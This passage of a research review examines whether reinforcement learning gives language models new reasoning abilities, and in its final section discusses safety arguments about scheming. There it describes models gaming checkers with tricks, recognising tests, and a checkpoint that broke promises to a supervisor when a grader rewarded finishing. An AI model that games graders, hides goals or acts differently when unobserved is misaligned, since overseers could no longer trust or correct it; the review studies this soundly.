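The base model solved some puzzles in all 15 tasks for which the researchers published curves. It reached 100% on dice with 8,192 attempts and 90% on 20-point graph colouring with 4,096. "Regardless of the amount of sampling" therefore overstates the base model's failures, at least with the more lenient checking. But going from almost no successes to 88% on the first attempt is still a very large change, and ProRL kept its lead on arc_1d and two other tasks at the largest budget tested.

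The base model's late catch-up is less certain than its results up to 1,024 attempts. On arc_1d, ProRL's coverage barely changed between 256 and 1,024 attempts, then rose from 58% to 68% at 2,048. Between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, the base model's coverage rose by 11 points on arc_1d and from 41% to 76% on 20-point graph colouring. Under fixed conditions, each extra attempt should on average solve fewer new problems than the one before, so some part of the test may have changed above 1,024 attempts.

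These tasks are also more familiar to the base model than you would expect from its initial scores. Graph colouring is a standard textbook topic, so the pretraining text very probably covered it, even if the required answer format was new.

On the last two tasks in the table, ProRL does much better than the base model on one attempt but gains almost nothing from another thousand. Its score on leg counting is 30% at both two attempts and 1,024, so it seems to solve some puzzles nearly every time and the others never. The base model's 100% on family relationships could come largely from guessing, because the answer is presumably one of a few kinship words, and 1,024 varied guesses would usually include it.

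### Counting solutions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues also compared the models on each of 3,404 questions from mathematics, science, code, logic and factual tests. They sampled up to 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and 2,048 elsewhere. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved at least once. In mathematics alone, it gained 9 and lost 62.

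This count doesn't directly test ProRL's main claim, because it leaves out the Reasoning Gym puzzles. The losses also include questions where a single correct answer may be a lucky guess, and the base model had more chances to guess correctly because its final answers were more varied than ProRL's. Of the 163 questions that the first version of ProRL lost, 26 came from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where one correct answer in 2,048 may well be a guess.

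Luck is a poorer explanation for the losses in code. On one version of LiveCodeBench, ProRL's first version lost 21 problems and gained 10.

Larger models lost fewer questions. Four models with 7 or 14 billion parameters each lost between 23 and 86 questions and gained between 8 and 28. AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained 5 mathematics questions and lost 9 in this test, whereas in Yang's test at 128 attempts it solved more new problems than it lost. The two tests used different problems and different numbers of attempts.

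ProRL could have both expanded what the model can solve and reduced its coverage, because the effect of training varied by problem. On some puzzle types in the training data, the trained model solves almost every puzzle on the first attempt, including ones the base model missed in 1,024 attempts. On competition mathematics, it improves on most hard problems but no longer solves about 3% of those tested, which is how Yang could find a large gain with one attempt per problem and a small loss with 128.

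More training steps don't produce expansion by themselves. Wu and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and sampled 256 answers per question at points during training. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps, it had gained only 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. ProRL's first version lost only 26 questions on this benchmark. The smaller loss may be due to its KL penalty, its resets or its wider mix of tasks, but the ProRL test also sampled more answers per question, which would hide some losses.

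### Partial credit on unfamiliar puzzles

ProRL's mixed training data make it hard to tell how any one ability arose. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model on one family of unfamiliar puzzles at a time. They took Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players sort robots that carry strips of coloured tape, and turned it into a small new programming language. A program in this language can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one at the end, and branch on the colour at the front. In the family called HAS, the model has to write a program that accepts tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

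Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If the attempts are independent, 12,800 failures imply with 95% confidence that its average success rate is below about 1 in 4,300. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, made no progress because every rollout failed.

Sun and colleagues first rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. This partial credit soon stopped helping, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct, but by then it had improved the model enough for it to succeed occasionally. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved the whole test set.

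The large batches help explain why the second stage could work. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, just over half of the steps would include at least one correct program. The researchers call the sudden rise grokking, although the training score itself stays near zero until the jump, unlike in ordinary grokking.

This is better evidence of a new ability than the ProRL puzzles, since the language was new, the base model solved no puzzles within the stated budget, and the main recipe used no teacher. The test cases did provide outside information by showing which wrong programs were closer to working. The jump from 0% to 100% probably reflects a single discovery, because one method for tracking a pattern would solve every puzzle in the family. Ordinary programming uses very similar methods, so the model may have adapted something it already knew to the new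 language.

Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were similar enough. Training on more general pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for HAS, while training on puzzles of similar difficulty about comparing numbers didn't. On PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, the model's partial-credit score rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

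### A few solutions from a teacher

Grading mathematics by the final answer usually gives no partial credit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead had a teacher model write solutions to a few hard problems. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 of the model's answers to every training problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. The teacher then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions with supervised learning, then trained it with GRPO on problems chosen to match its current ability.

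Cai and colleagues report that average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics tests rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The number of unsolved test problems, summed over the models, fell from 538 to 350. They say 226 of the 538 became solvable, which implies that 38 problems the base models could solve became unsolved.

These figures have problems. The published pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count given is 86. Some starting scores are implausibly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 15.2% on MATH-500 before this training, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 85.0% for ProRL's base model, which has less than a fifth as many parameters. A tight limit on answer length could explain the low score, in which case some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

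Even if the gain at large $k$ holds up, it isn't evidence about what a model can learn from its own rollouts, because the teacher supplied complete solutions. But each model received only 60 to 103 solutions over the three rounds, so a little outside help might be enough to start reinforcement learning on problems that otherwise give no signal, as Zhu and Han also found with partial solutions used as hints. The comparison includes no model that learned from the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much the solutions and the reinforcement learning each contributed.

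### Rewarding success across several attempts

Developers can also change what the reward favours without bringing in solutions or partial credit. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study training that maximises pass@k instead of the success rate of one attempt. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best distribution is still the base distribution with more weight on correct answers, but the penalty now acts as if its strength were

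$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

where $p^*$ is the success rate after training. When $p^*$ is high, another success adds almost nothing to pass@k, so the effective penalty is large and training leaves the problem nearly alone. When $p^*$ is low, the effective penalty is up to $k$ times weaker than usual.

Solving their equation for $p^*$ with $\beta = 0.2$ and $k = 8$ gives these success rates for a single attempt:

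| Base model | After ordinary training | After training for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.16 |

Training on the pass@8 objective sacrifices a lot of single-attempt accuracy on easier problems but gives more weight to hard ones. A problem that starts with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 ends with a pass@8 of about 89%.

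The last row is only a theoretical optimum, because the objective doesn't make a first success any easier to find.

Matrenok and colleagues turn the formula into a method called KAPPO, which estimates each problem's base success rate from a fixed set of samples and adjusts the reward or penalty accordingly. They report that changing $k$ directly controls sharpening in mathematics and code, and that KAPPO matches methods that train on groups of $k$ answers while using a fraction of the compute. Apart from the checker, all the information comes from the model's own answers. If this training raises coverage, it may do so by preserving solutions that ordinary training would have crowded out, so higher pass@k alone wouldn't prove that the model had found new ones.

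### What frontier systems can show

By 2026, frontier systems had solved some open mathematical problems. If nobody had published a solution, the system can't simply have recalled one. But we can't tell from this whether reinforcement learning created the necessary ability, because several stages of development can each make a solution more likely.

Suppose a proof needs ten difficult steps and a pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would find the whole proof about once in 10 billion attempts. If mid-training raises the success rate on each step to 30%, the chance becomes about 1 in 170,000, and if reinforcement learning then raises it to 50%, the chance becomes about 1 in 1,000. With 5,000 attempts and a reliable proof checker, the system would have about a 99% chance of finding the proof, compared with about 3% without reinforcement learning. Mid-training improves the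 odds more than reinforcement learning does, but the system would probably fail without reinforcement learning or with only a few attempts. An observer who sees only the finished proof can't tell how much each stage contributed.

To separate the effects of the training stages, a developer would have to save the model after each one and test every version on the same problems, with the same tools, token limit, checker and number of attempts. The developer would also have to report the failures, since a list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate.

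*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) makes a partial comparison of this kind with 14 pairs of open models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. Each pair consists of a pretrained model and its released, post-trained version. The three tests required the models to use tools over several turns, which is much rarer in pretraining text than mathematics. The post-trained models were usually better on one attempt, but the pretrained models often overtook them within 128 attempts.

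On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the pretrained 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model completed 88% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. The post-trained model succeeded on every attempt for 26% of tasks, while the pretrained model did so for none. As with ProRL on leg counting, post-training increased the share of tasks on which the model nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

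The result depends on how Oh and colleagues ran the models. They gave the pretrained models a simple system prompt and accepted more loosely written tool calls. On one test, this raised the average pass@32 of eight pretrained models from 15% to 49%. Without this help, post-training would have seemed to create abilities that the pretrained models could already use. For the main comparison, they also switched off the long reasoning mode in post-trained models that had one, which may have hidden some of what reinforcement learning added.

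These pairs also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because post-training can include supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between answers, and the developers haven't fully disclosed how they trained the models. The models are smaller than the leading commercial systems, so a similar test of those systems could turn out differently.

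## Experiments in which the pretraining content is known

Nobody outside the companies that built the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models knows exactly what text they were pretrained on, so a skill that seems to appear during reinforcement learning may already have been in that text. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a task that no existing text describes, or by pretraining a small model from scratch on text they chose. Either way, they know whether the skills they are testing were in the pretraining text. The drawback is that the tasks are artificial and most of the models are small.

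### Teaching functions first and composition second

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 deletes any character that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts brackets around each character. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code for one function at a time and collected its correct answers. Then they removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these answers, so that it had to learn what each name meant. Later prompts also identified the functions only by name.

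Reinforcement learning then used problems such as func_15(func_16("hello")). Here func_16 runs first and gives "helo", which func_15 turns into «h»«e»«l»«o». The reverse order, func_16(func_15("hello")), gives «h»«e»«l»«l»«o» because the brackets separate the two l's before func_16 can delete one. The reward depended only on the final string.

Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, one for training and one for testing. After reinforcement learning on single functions alone, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, less than 25% of two-function problems, and almost none with three or more. If it had applied two functions in turn, each with 90% accuracy, it would have solved about 81% of the two-function problems, so it lacked the ability to combine functions.

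Training on two-function problems produced much of that ability. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although the model had never trained on problems with more than two.

Supervised training on the same problems, using rejection fine-tuning, improved accuracy on three functions by less than one percentage point. In this method, researchers sample the model's answers, keep the correct ones, train the model to predict them, and repeat. Unlike GRPO, rejection fine-tuning never directly penalises a wrong answer, which may explain part of the difference in results.

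Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, report a similar contrast. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements in which they could check every step. Rejection fine-tuning helped early and then levelled off, while the model trained with reinforcement learning went on to solve held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. It first became more reliable at single replacements, then merged several into one larger valid step that it reused. Rejection fine-tuning instead led to many invalid shortcuts.

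Yuan and colleagues also had another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, sort the answers to three-function problems by type of mistake. Before training on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for instance by analysing only one function, and more than a third misread its structure. After training, no answers ignored the composition, and the most common failure, at 55%, was an error within a single function.

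These mistakes also suggest a less impressive explanation. The first stage trained the model on more than 100,000 answers that each involved one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, reinforcement learning partly repaired a habit that the experiment had created. Giving the original model the code for both functions would show how well it could compose them before the fine-tuning.

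Transfer to another task is harder to explain in this way. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills of both tasks, then used reinforcement learning on strings only:

| Basic Countdown skills | Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
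| Yes | None | about 17% |
| Yes | Single functions | about 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | 35% |
| No | Single functions and pairs | failed completely |

Practice at composing strings doubled accuracy on an arithmetic task, but only in a model that already had the arithmetic skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also supports teaching separate skills before using reinforcement learning to train a model to combine them. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained in this order scored 36.9% on the hardest test setting, compared with 10.5% after supervised fine-tuning on combined problems.

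### How comparisons over many attempts could miss this

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier pass@k studies mostly trained and tested models on problems that the base model could already solve with enough attempts, so the models had little need to learn a new skill. Averages over mixed benchmarks could also hide a gain in one skill if the problems required other skills that hadn't improved. They call the result a "reranking illusion".

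Their own results fit this account. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, just as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. On problems with more functions, the lead widened with more attempts. On problems with five functions, it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

The trained model's lead can widen with more attempts even if the starting model already had some chance of success. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 4%, the lead is 4 percentage points with one attempt and about 90 with 1,024, but the starting model would catch up after tens of thousands of attempts. Yuan and colleagues call the widening lead clear evidence that the model acquired a new skill, but the curves support this only for up to about 1,000 attempts.

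The 5% starting score on three functions doesn't prove the opposite either. Some functions leave some strings unchanged (func_16 does nothing to "abc"), so a model can sometimes skip a function and still get the right answer.

### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested whether the gains from RL depend on what pretraining covered in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program built each problem from a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turned it into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo. Problems with more arithmetic operations were harder. An answer counted as correct only if all the intermediate steps were also right, which excluded lucky guesses.

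Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, whichever range they trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the pretrained model almost never succeeded. The largest gain was 42%. There were no such gains when the training problems were well inside the pretraining range or too far beyond it.

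The paper calls the range from 11 to 14 operations the model's edge of competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds within 128 attempts. It recommends choosing training problems by this criterion and choosing again as the model improves. Some longer runs use similar curricula.

This could explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion on mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while studies of unfamiliar puzzles did find expansion. But the result on easy problems is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pretrained model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise.

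A second experiment measured how much pretraining a model needs in a new setting before reinforcement learning can help there. Pretraining included problems with 2 to 20 operations in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds of story equally, with problems of all lengths. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to those stories. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

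If the one per cent is a share of tokens, it comes to 100 million tokens of simple examples. Pretraining always used 10 billion tokens in total, so we can't tell whether a much larger model would need the same share or only a similar number of examples.

### Multiplying the success rates of single steps

Why would practice on 11 to 14 operations help with 20? Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a simple explanation. If a problem $q$ needs $M$ steps and success on each is independent of the others, the chance of solving it is

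$$P(q) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{M} P(s_j)$$

where $P(s_j)$ is the chance of getting step $j$ right. Five steps at 60% each succeed together 7.8% of the time ($0.6^5$). If training raises each step to 95%, they succeed 77.4% of the time. The same improvement matters far more on longer problems:

| Steps | Each step at 60% | Each step at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 77.4% |
| 20 | about 1 in 27,000 | 36% |
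| 50 | about 1 in 120 billion | 7.7% |

This looks like ordinary sharpening on a single step, but over 50 steps it raises the model's chance of solving the problem from almost zero to about 1 in 13, without any new kind of step.

Wang, Li and colleagues generated problems in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Success on whole expressions correlated with the product of the single-step success rates, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Some skills, including single operations, got worse while the average improved.

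This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who found that practice on single functions hardly helped with pairs. A likely explanation is that the product applies only when the model attempts every step. If it does so with probability $c$, the success rate is roughly $c$ times the product. Yuan and colleagues' model solved less than 25% of pairs when the product was about 81%, so $c$ was at most about 0.31. The models in the algebra experiment may already have known to work through an expression one operation at a time.

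Wang, Li and colleagues describe their result as a new capability, but that description depends on their thresholds. They treat a model as incapable of solving a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, and as capable if the rate is at least 12.5%. In their example, the success rate on each of five steps rises from 30% to 70%, which raises the rate for the whole problem from 0.24% to 16.8%. They expect a model at 0.24% to fail in all 128 attempts, but it would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, and a 92% chance in 1,024 attempts.

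### When a reward for the final answer finds the right steps

A model may know every step and still have to discover which ones to put together. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* analyses this problem for an idealised model that has a fixed set of skills and picks one at each step. Whether training makes a choice more common depends on what the paper calls the task-advantage ratio:

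$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{skill chosen at this step})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{skill not chosen at this step})}$$

Training reinforces the skill at that step if the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1.

Suppose a model can either start a problem properly or take a shortcut that gives the right answer 20% of the time. A proper start leads to the right answer only if the model also gets the next step right. If one model gets that step right 50% of the time, the ratio of the proper start's success rate to the shortcut's is 2.5, so training favours the proper start. If a weaker model with the same skills gets it right only 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.5, so training initially favours the shortcut.

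When every correct step has this advantage, the number of updates needed to learn the whole combination grows with the square of its length. Without the advantage, the number can grow exponentially.

Like Liu's theory, this one assumes that training never changes the skills themselves. Liu treats each skill as a whole strategy, but here each skill is a single step, and training can combine steps into a sequence that the starting model would almost never have produced. So this theory, unlike Liu's, allows training to widen what a language model can solve.

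### Choosing among methods from pretraining

When the pretraining data already contains several complete methods, reinforcement learning may do little more than make the model favour one. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions in recognisable formats, two written as code and one in ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on GSM8K's school-level problems and tracked which format the models used.

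In a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three formats, one of the code formats, TinyGSM, became the dominant output format within the first pass through the training problems. Accuracy on one attempt rose most during the same period. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers rose by about 5%, while pass@64 fell slightly by the end. A stronger KL penalty kept some of the other formats and prevented the fall in pass@64, with little loss of accuracy on one attempt.

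Reinforcement learning usually favored the format in which the model was already most accurate, which was not always the most common one. One model began with 28% of its answers in TinyGSM's format and 62% in the other code format, but switched to TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the other code format in pretraining, the starting proportions hardly changed, but the model settled on that less accurate format and ended up performing worse. The 1-billion-parameter model, given the same mixture of all three formats, mostly answered in ordinary language after reinforcement learning.

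This is the same kind of change as Qwen2.5-Math's move to code, except that here we know where the format came from. Zhang, Neubig and Yue would also predict it, because the worked solutions in pretraining were based on the GSM8K training questions that Zhao and colleagues then used for reinforcement learning. Since the experiment tested only problems that pretraining covered heavily, it can't show that reinforcement learning only selects formats elsewhere. Even on these problems there was some refinement, because accuracy also improved in a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, which had no other format to switch to.

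*Select and Improve* tested what happens when a useful method is missing. Some of its finite-field problems give a starting number and ask for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backwards by undoing the operations. The researchers fine-tuned models on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture, and each version reached about 80% on problems with two to five steps.

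They then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The model trained on both methods learned which one suited which problem and reached at least 95%. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, and neither learned the other method. These runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a KL penalty and at most 1,000 training steps, so a longer search might have had a different result. However, the missing method was simple, and using it would have earned the models more reward.

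### Predicting the gains in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model was rewarded only if it found every move of the solution.

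Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a model's error in predicting human moves after pretraining was a good predictor of its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The researchers found the same pattern with a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

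As the total computing power used to train the 20-million-parameter model grew, the share for reinforcement learning that gave the best single-attempt scores rose from 5% to 32%. In the larger models, reinforcement learning left pass@16 (the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts) nearly flat or slightly lower, and extra pretraining often raised it more.

The average stayed flat, but individual puzzles changed in opposite directions. On easy ones, training strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made a nearly absent correct move common, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Shen and colleagues take the increase in rare correct moves as evidence that training does more than sharpen. However, their comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, which might have found those moves with more attempts.

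### Is a new combination a new ability?

One objection is that composing known skills is still elicitation. This holds if an ability is new only when one of its components is new, but almost no ability would meet that standard. Every computer program combines a small set of machine instructions, and a student who knows the rules of arithmetic would gain no new ability by learning long division. Distillation would often add no new ability either, because many worked solutions consist of steps the smaller model can already take. Yet sceptics use distillation as their example of a model gaining something new.

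If an ability counts as new when the base model never shows it within a stated number of attempts, then whether training created it depends on how many steps the problem has. The same improvement in per-step accuracy, from 60% to 95%, would count as elicitation on a five-step problem and as creation on a 50-step problem.

Yuan and colleagues use a third definition, under which a new skill is a strategy for combining existing abilities that lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Their best evidence is that the strategy also works for untrained functions, greater depth and a different task. Memorising the answers to certain pairs would not count as a new skill under this definition, and neither would switching formats, as Echo Chamber's models do.

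Up to this point the disagreement is about a word. How far composition extends is a factual question, and experiments can settle it.

So far, composition seems to extend some way and then weaken. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy halved when the number of composed functions rose from three to four. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle expressions of unfamiliar shape and problems with more numbers. But the models learned shallow, balanced expressions first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones, even at the same depth.

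Training on composed problems also helps in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. The models' pretraining is unknown and the scores are averages over eight answers, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the chains with more attempts.

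Results are much worse when a problem needs a different method instead of a longer chain. Sun and colleagues found that models trained to write simulation programs could combine two kinds of simulation, but their scores stayed near zero on qualitatively new types of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. The researchers suggest that code is unusually easy to compose because a program can join two modules. *OMEGA* likewise reports accuracy near zero in most settings that require a new strategy. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Qin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they could already plan, while weak planning limited them on unfamiliar problems.

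The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, whose models built larger steps out of smaller ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before GRPO. It also used the new steps on a type of circuit problem that had never required them in training. But in the small model, such steps appeared only if pretraining had organised the basic replacements into procedures that reinforcement learning could later compress.

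## Whether light reinforcement learning would limit the shaping of goals

The safety argument for light reinforcement learning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most useful reasoning ability is in place before reinforcement learning begins.
2. Bringing it out takes little optimisation.
3. The pressure on a model's goals grows with the amount of reinforcement learning.
4. Stopping early therefore costs little capability, and it lowers the risk that training produces a model with goals of its own that it hides.

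How much improvement a model misses when training stops early depends on the task. In Yue and colleagues' longer run, most of the gain on held-out mathematics problems came in the first third. But Sun and colleagues' model solved hardly any of its unfamiliar puzzles until its success rate jumped suddenly after hundreds of steps, so a short run would have produced almost no improvement on them.

### Who has argued for the parts

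Different people have defended parts of this argument, often for other purposes. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs later. He describes two ways training might produce one. Training might by chance produce a goal that leads to good performance at first, and then reinforce it. Or, once the model understands how its training works, turning it into a schemer might be the easiest way to raise its reward. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model trained on varied, long tasks. He thought training on shorter tasks might lower the risk, but that claim is about the kind of task, not the number of updates.

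*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) calls it implausible that scaling up networks with pretraining and "light RLHF" would produce a schemer. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The essay explicitly excludes models deliberately trained to be agentic and autonomous, so it doesn't cover much of what developers now use reinforcement learning for.

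*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) comes closest to stating the whole argument. It argues that a reasoning model learns most of what it knows from human text, and that human-like reasoning rarely involves working hard on mathematics as cover for a secret plan. It also argues that reinforcement learning adds only a few megabytes of information, too little to replace human-like reasoning with something alien. Partly for these reasons, the essay lowers its estimate of the probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up safety research tenfold.

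That reasoning supports stopping early less than it seems to. The essay's guess is that DeepSeek's R1 was already trying as hard as it could after about 10 of its 10,000 training steps, and spent the rest learning which methods work. If so, most of the change in the model's aims happened in the first 0.1% of the run, and stopping after 1,000 steps would have produced a less skilled model with nearly all of the same change in aims.

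Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, defends the claim that pressure on goals grows with training. He thinks RLVR might supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns, even if it used half the computing power. In his view, models that get their abilities by imitating people also pick up a human range of behaviour, while reinforcement learning favours a high score by any available means. Additional RLVR further dilutes the niceness that a model got from imitation.

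Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring. He argues that if a comparatively small amount of RLVR already causes visible problems, that is a bad sign for models that will get much more of it. A reply to his essay adds that the share of information a model gets from RL is a poor guide to RL's effect on its goals, because goals take little information to specify. Choosing one of 1,000 characters that a model can already imitate takes about 10 bits, and a single step of R1-Zero's training, with 512 rollouts, could supply up to 512 bits. The small amount of information in rewards therefore wouldn't prevent training from selecting a bad character, though this doesn't show that any run has done so.

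### How much pressure does a gain require?

The "amount" of reinforcement learning could mean the number of examples, the number of rollouts or the distance the model moves, and these can differ widely. Training on a single example, for instance, still took nearly two million rollouts. The KL divergence from the base model measures the distance moved. To raise the success rate on one problem from $p$ to $q$, training needs a divergence of at least

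$$d(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The result is in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). These are the smallest divergences that reach a success rate of 0.90:

| Success rate in the base model | Least KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 |
| 0.001 | 5.9 |
| 0.000001 | 12.1 |

The minimum divergence needed to bring out an ability rises by about 2.1 nats for each tenfold drop in its success rate, so "light training" better describes what it takes to bring out common abilities than rare ones. The number of rollouts needed to find a first success grows much faster, from an average of 10 at a success rate of 0.1 to 1,000 at 0.001, while the minimum divergence rises only from 1.8 to 5.9 nats.

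These figures are lower bounds for a single problem, and they don't measure pressure on goals. The full divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = d(q,p) + q\,K_c + (1-q)\,K_w$$

where $K_c$ is the divergence among correct answers alone and $K_w$ the divergence among wrong ones. Training reaches the minimum if it makes all correct answers more likely by the same factor, as the KL-penalised optimum does. If it also changes which kind of correct answer the model prefers, $K_c$ is above zero.

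Suppose a base model passes the checker 10% of the time, and nine in ten of those passes are honest solutions while the rest are tricks that fool the checker. Training raises the pass rate to 90%. If honest solutions and tricks keep their proportions, this moves the model 1.8 nats. If the proportions reverse, so that nine in ten passes are tricks, it moves the model 3.3 nats. That is still well below the 5.9 nats needed to bring out a rare ability honestly, so the model that picked up the worse habit would have moved less.

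The divergence on one problem also does not show how much the model has changed on others. A model's answers to mathematics problems could change very little while its behaviour changes a great deal when it believes nobody is checking.

### Does the pressure grow during a run?

The best evidence that light reinforcement learning would limit the shaping of goals comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a situation is a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental reinforcement learning run. Two figures aren't enough to tell whether the rise came early or late, and recognising a test is not the same as having a goal. But recognising tests makes it easier for a model to hide a goal, and Carlsmith's requirements for scheming include a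 broader awareness, in which the model knows that it is in training and what training rewards.

A follow-up on the same run, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), measured something closer to a goal. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is the process that scores its answers. A model whose goal is to please the grader behaves like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore created conflicts between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend.

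They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set said whose preference the model should follow. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

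| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

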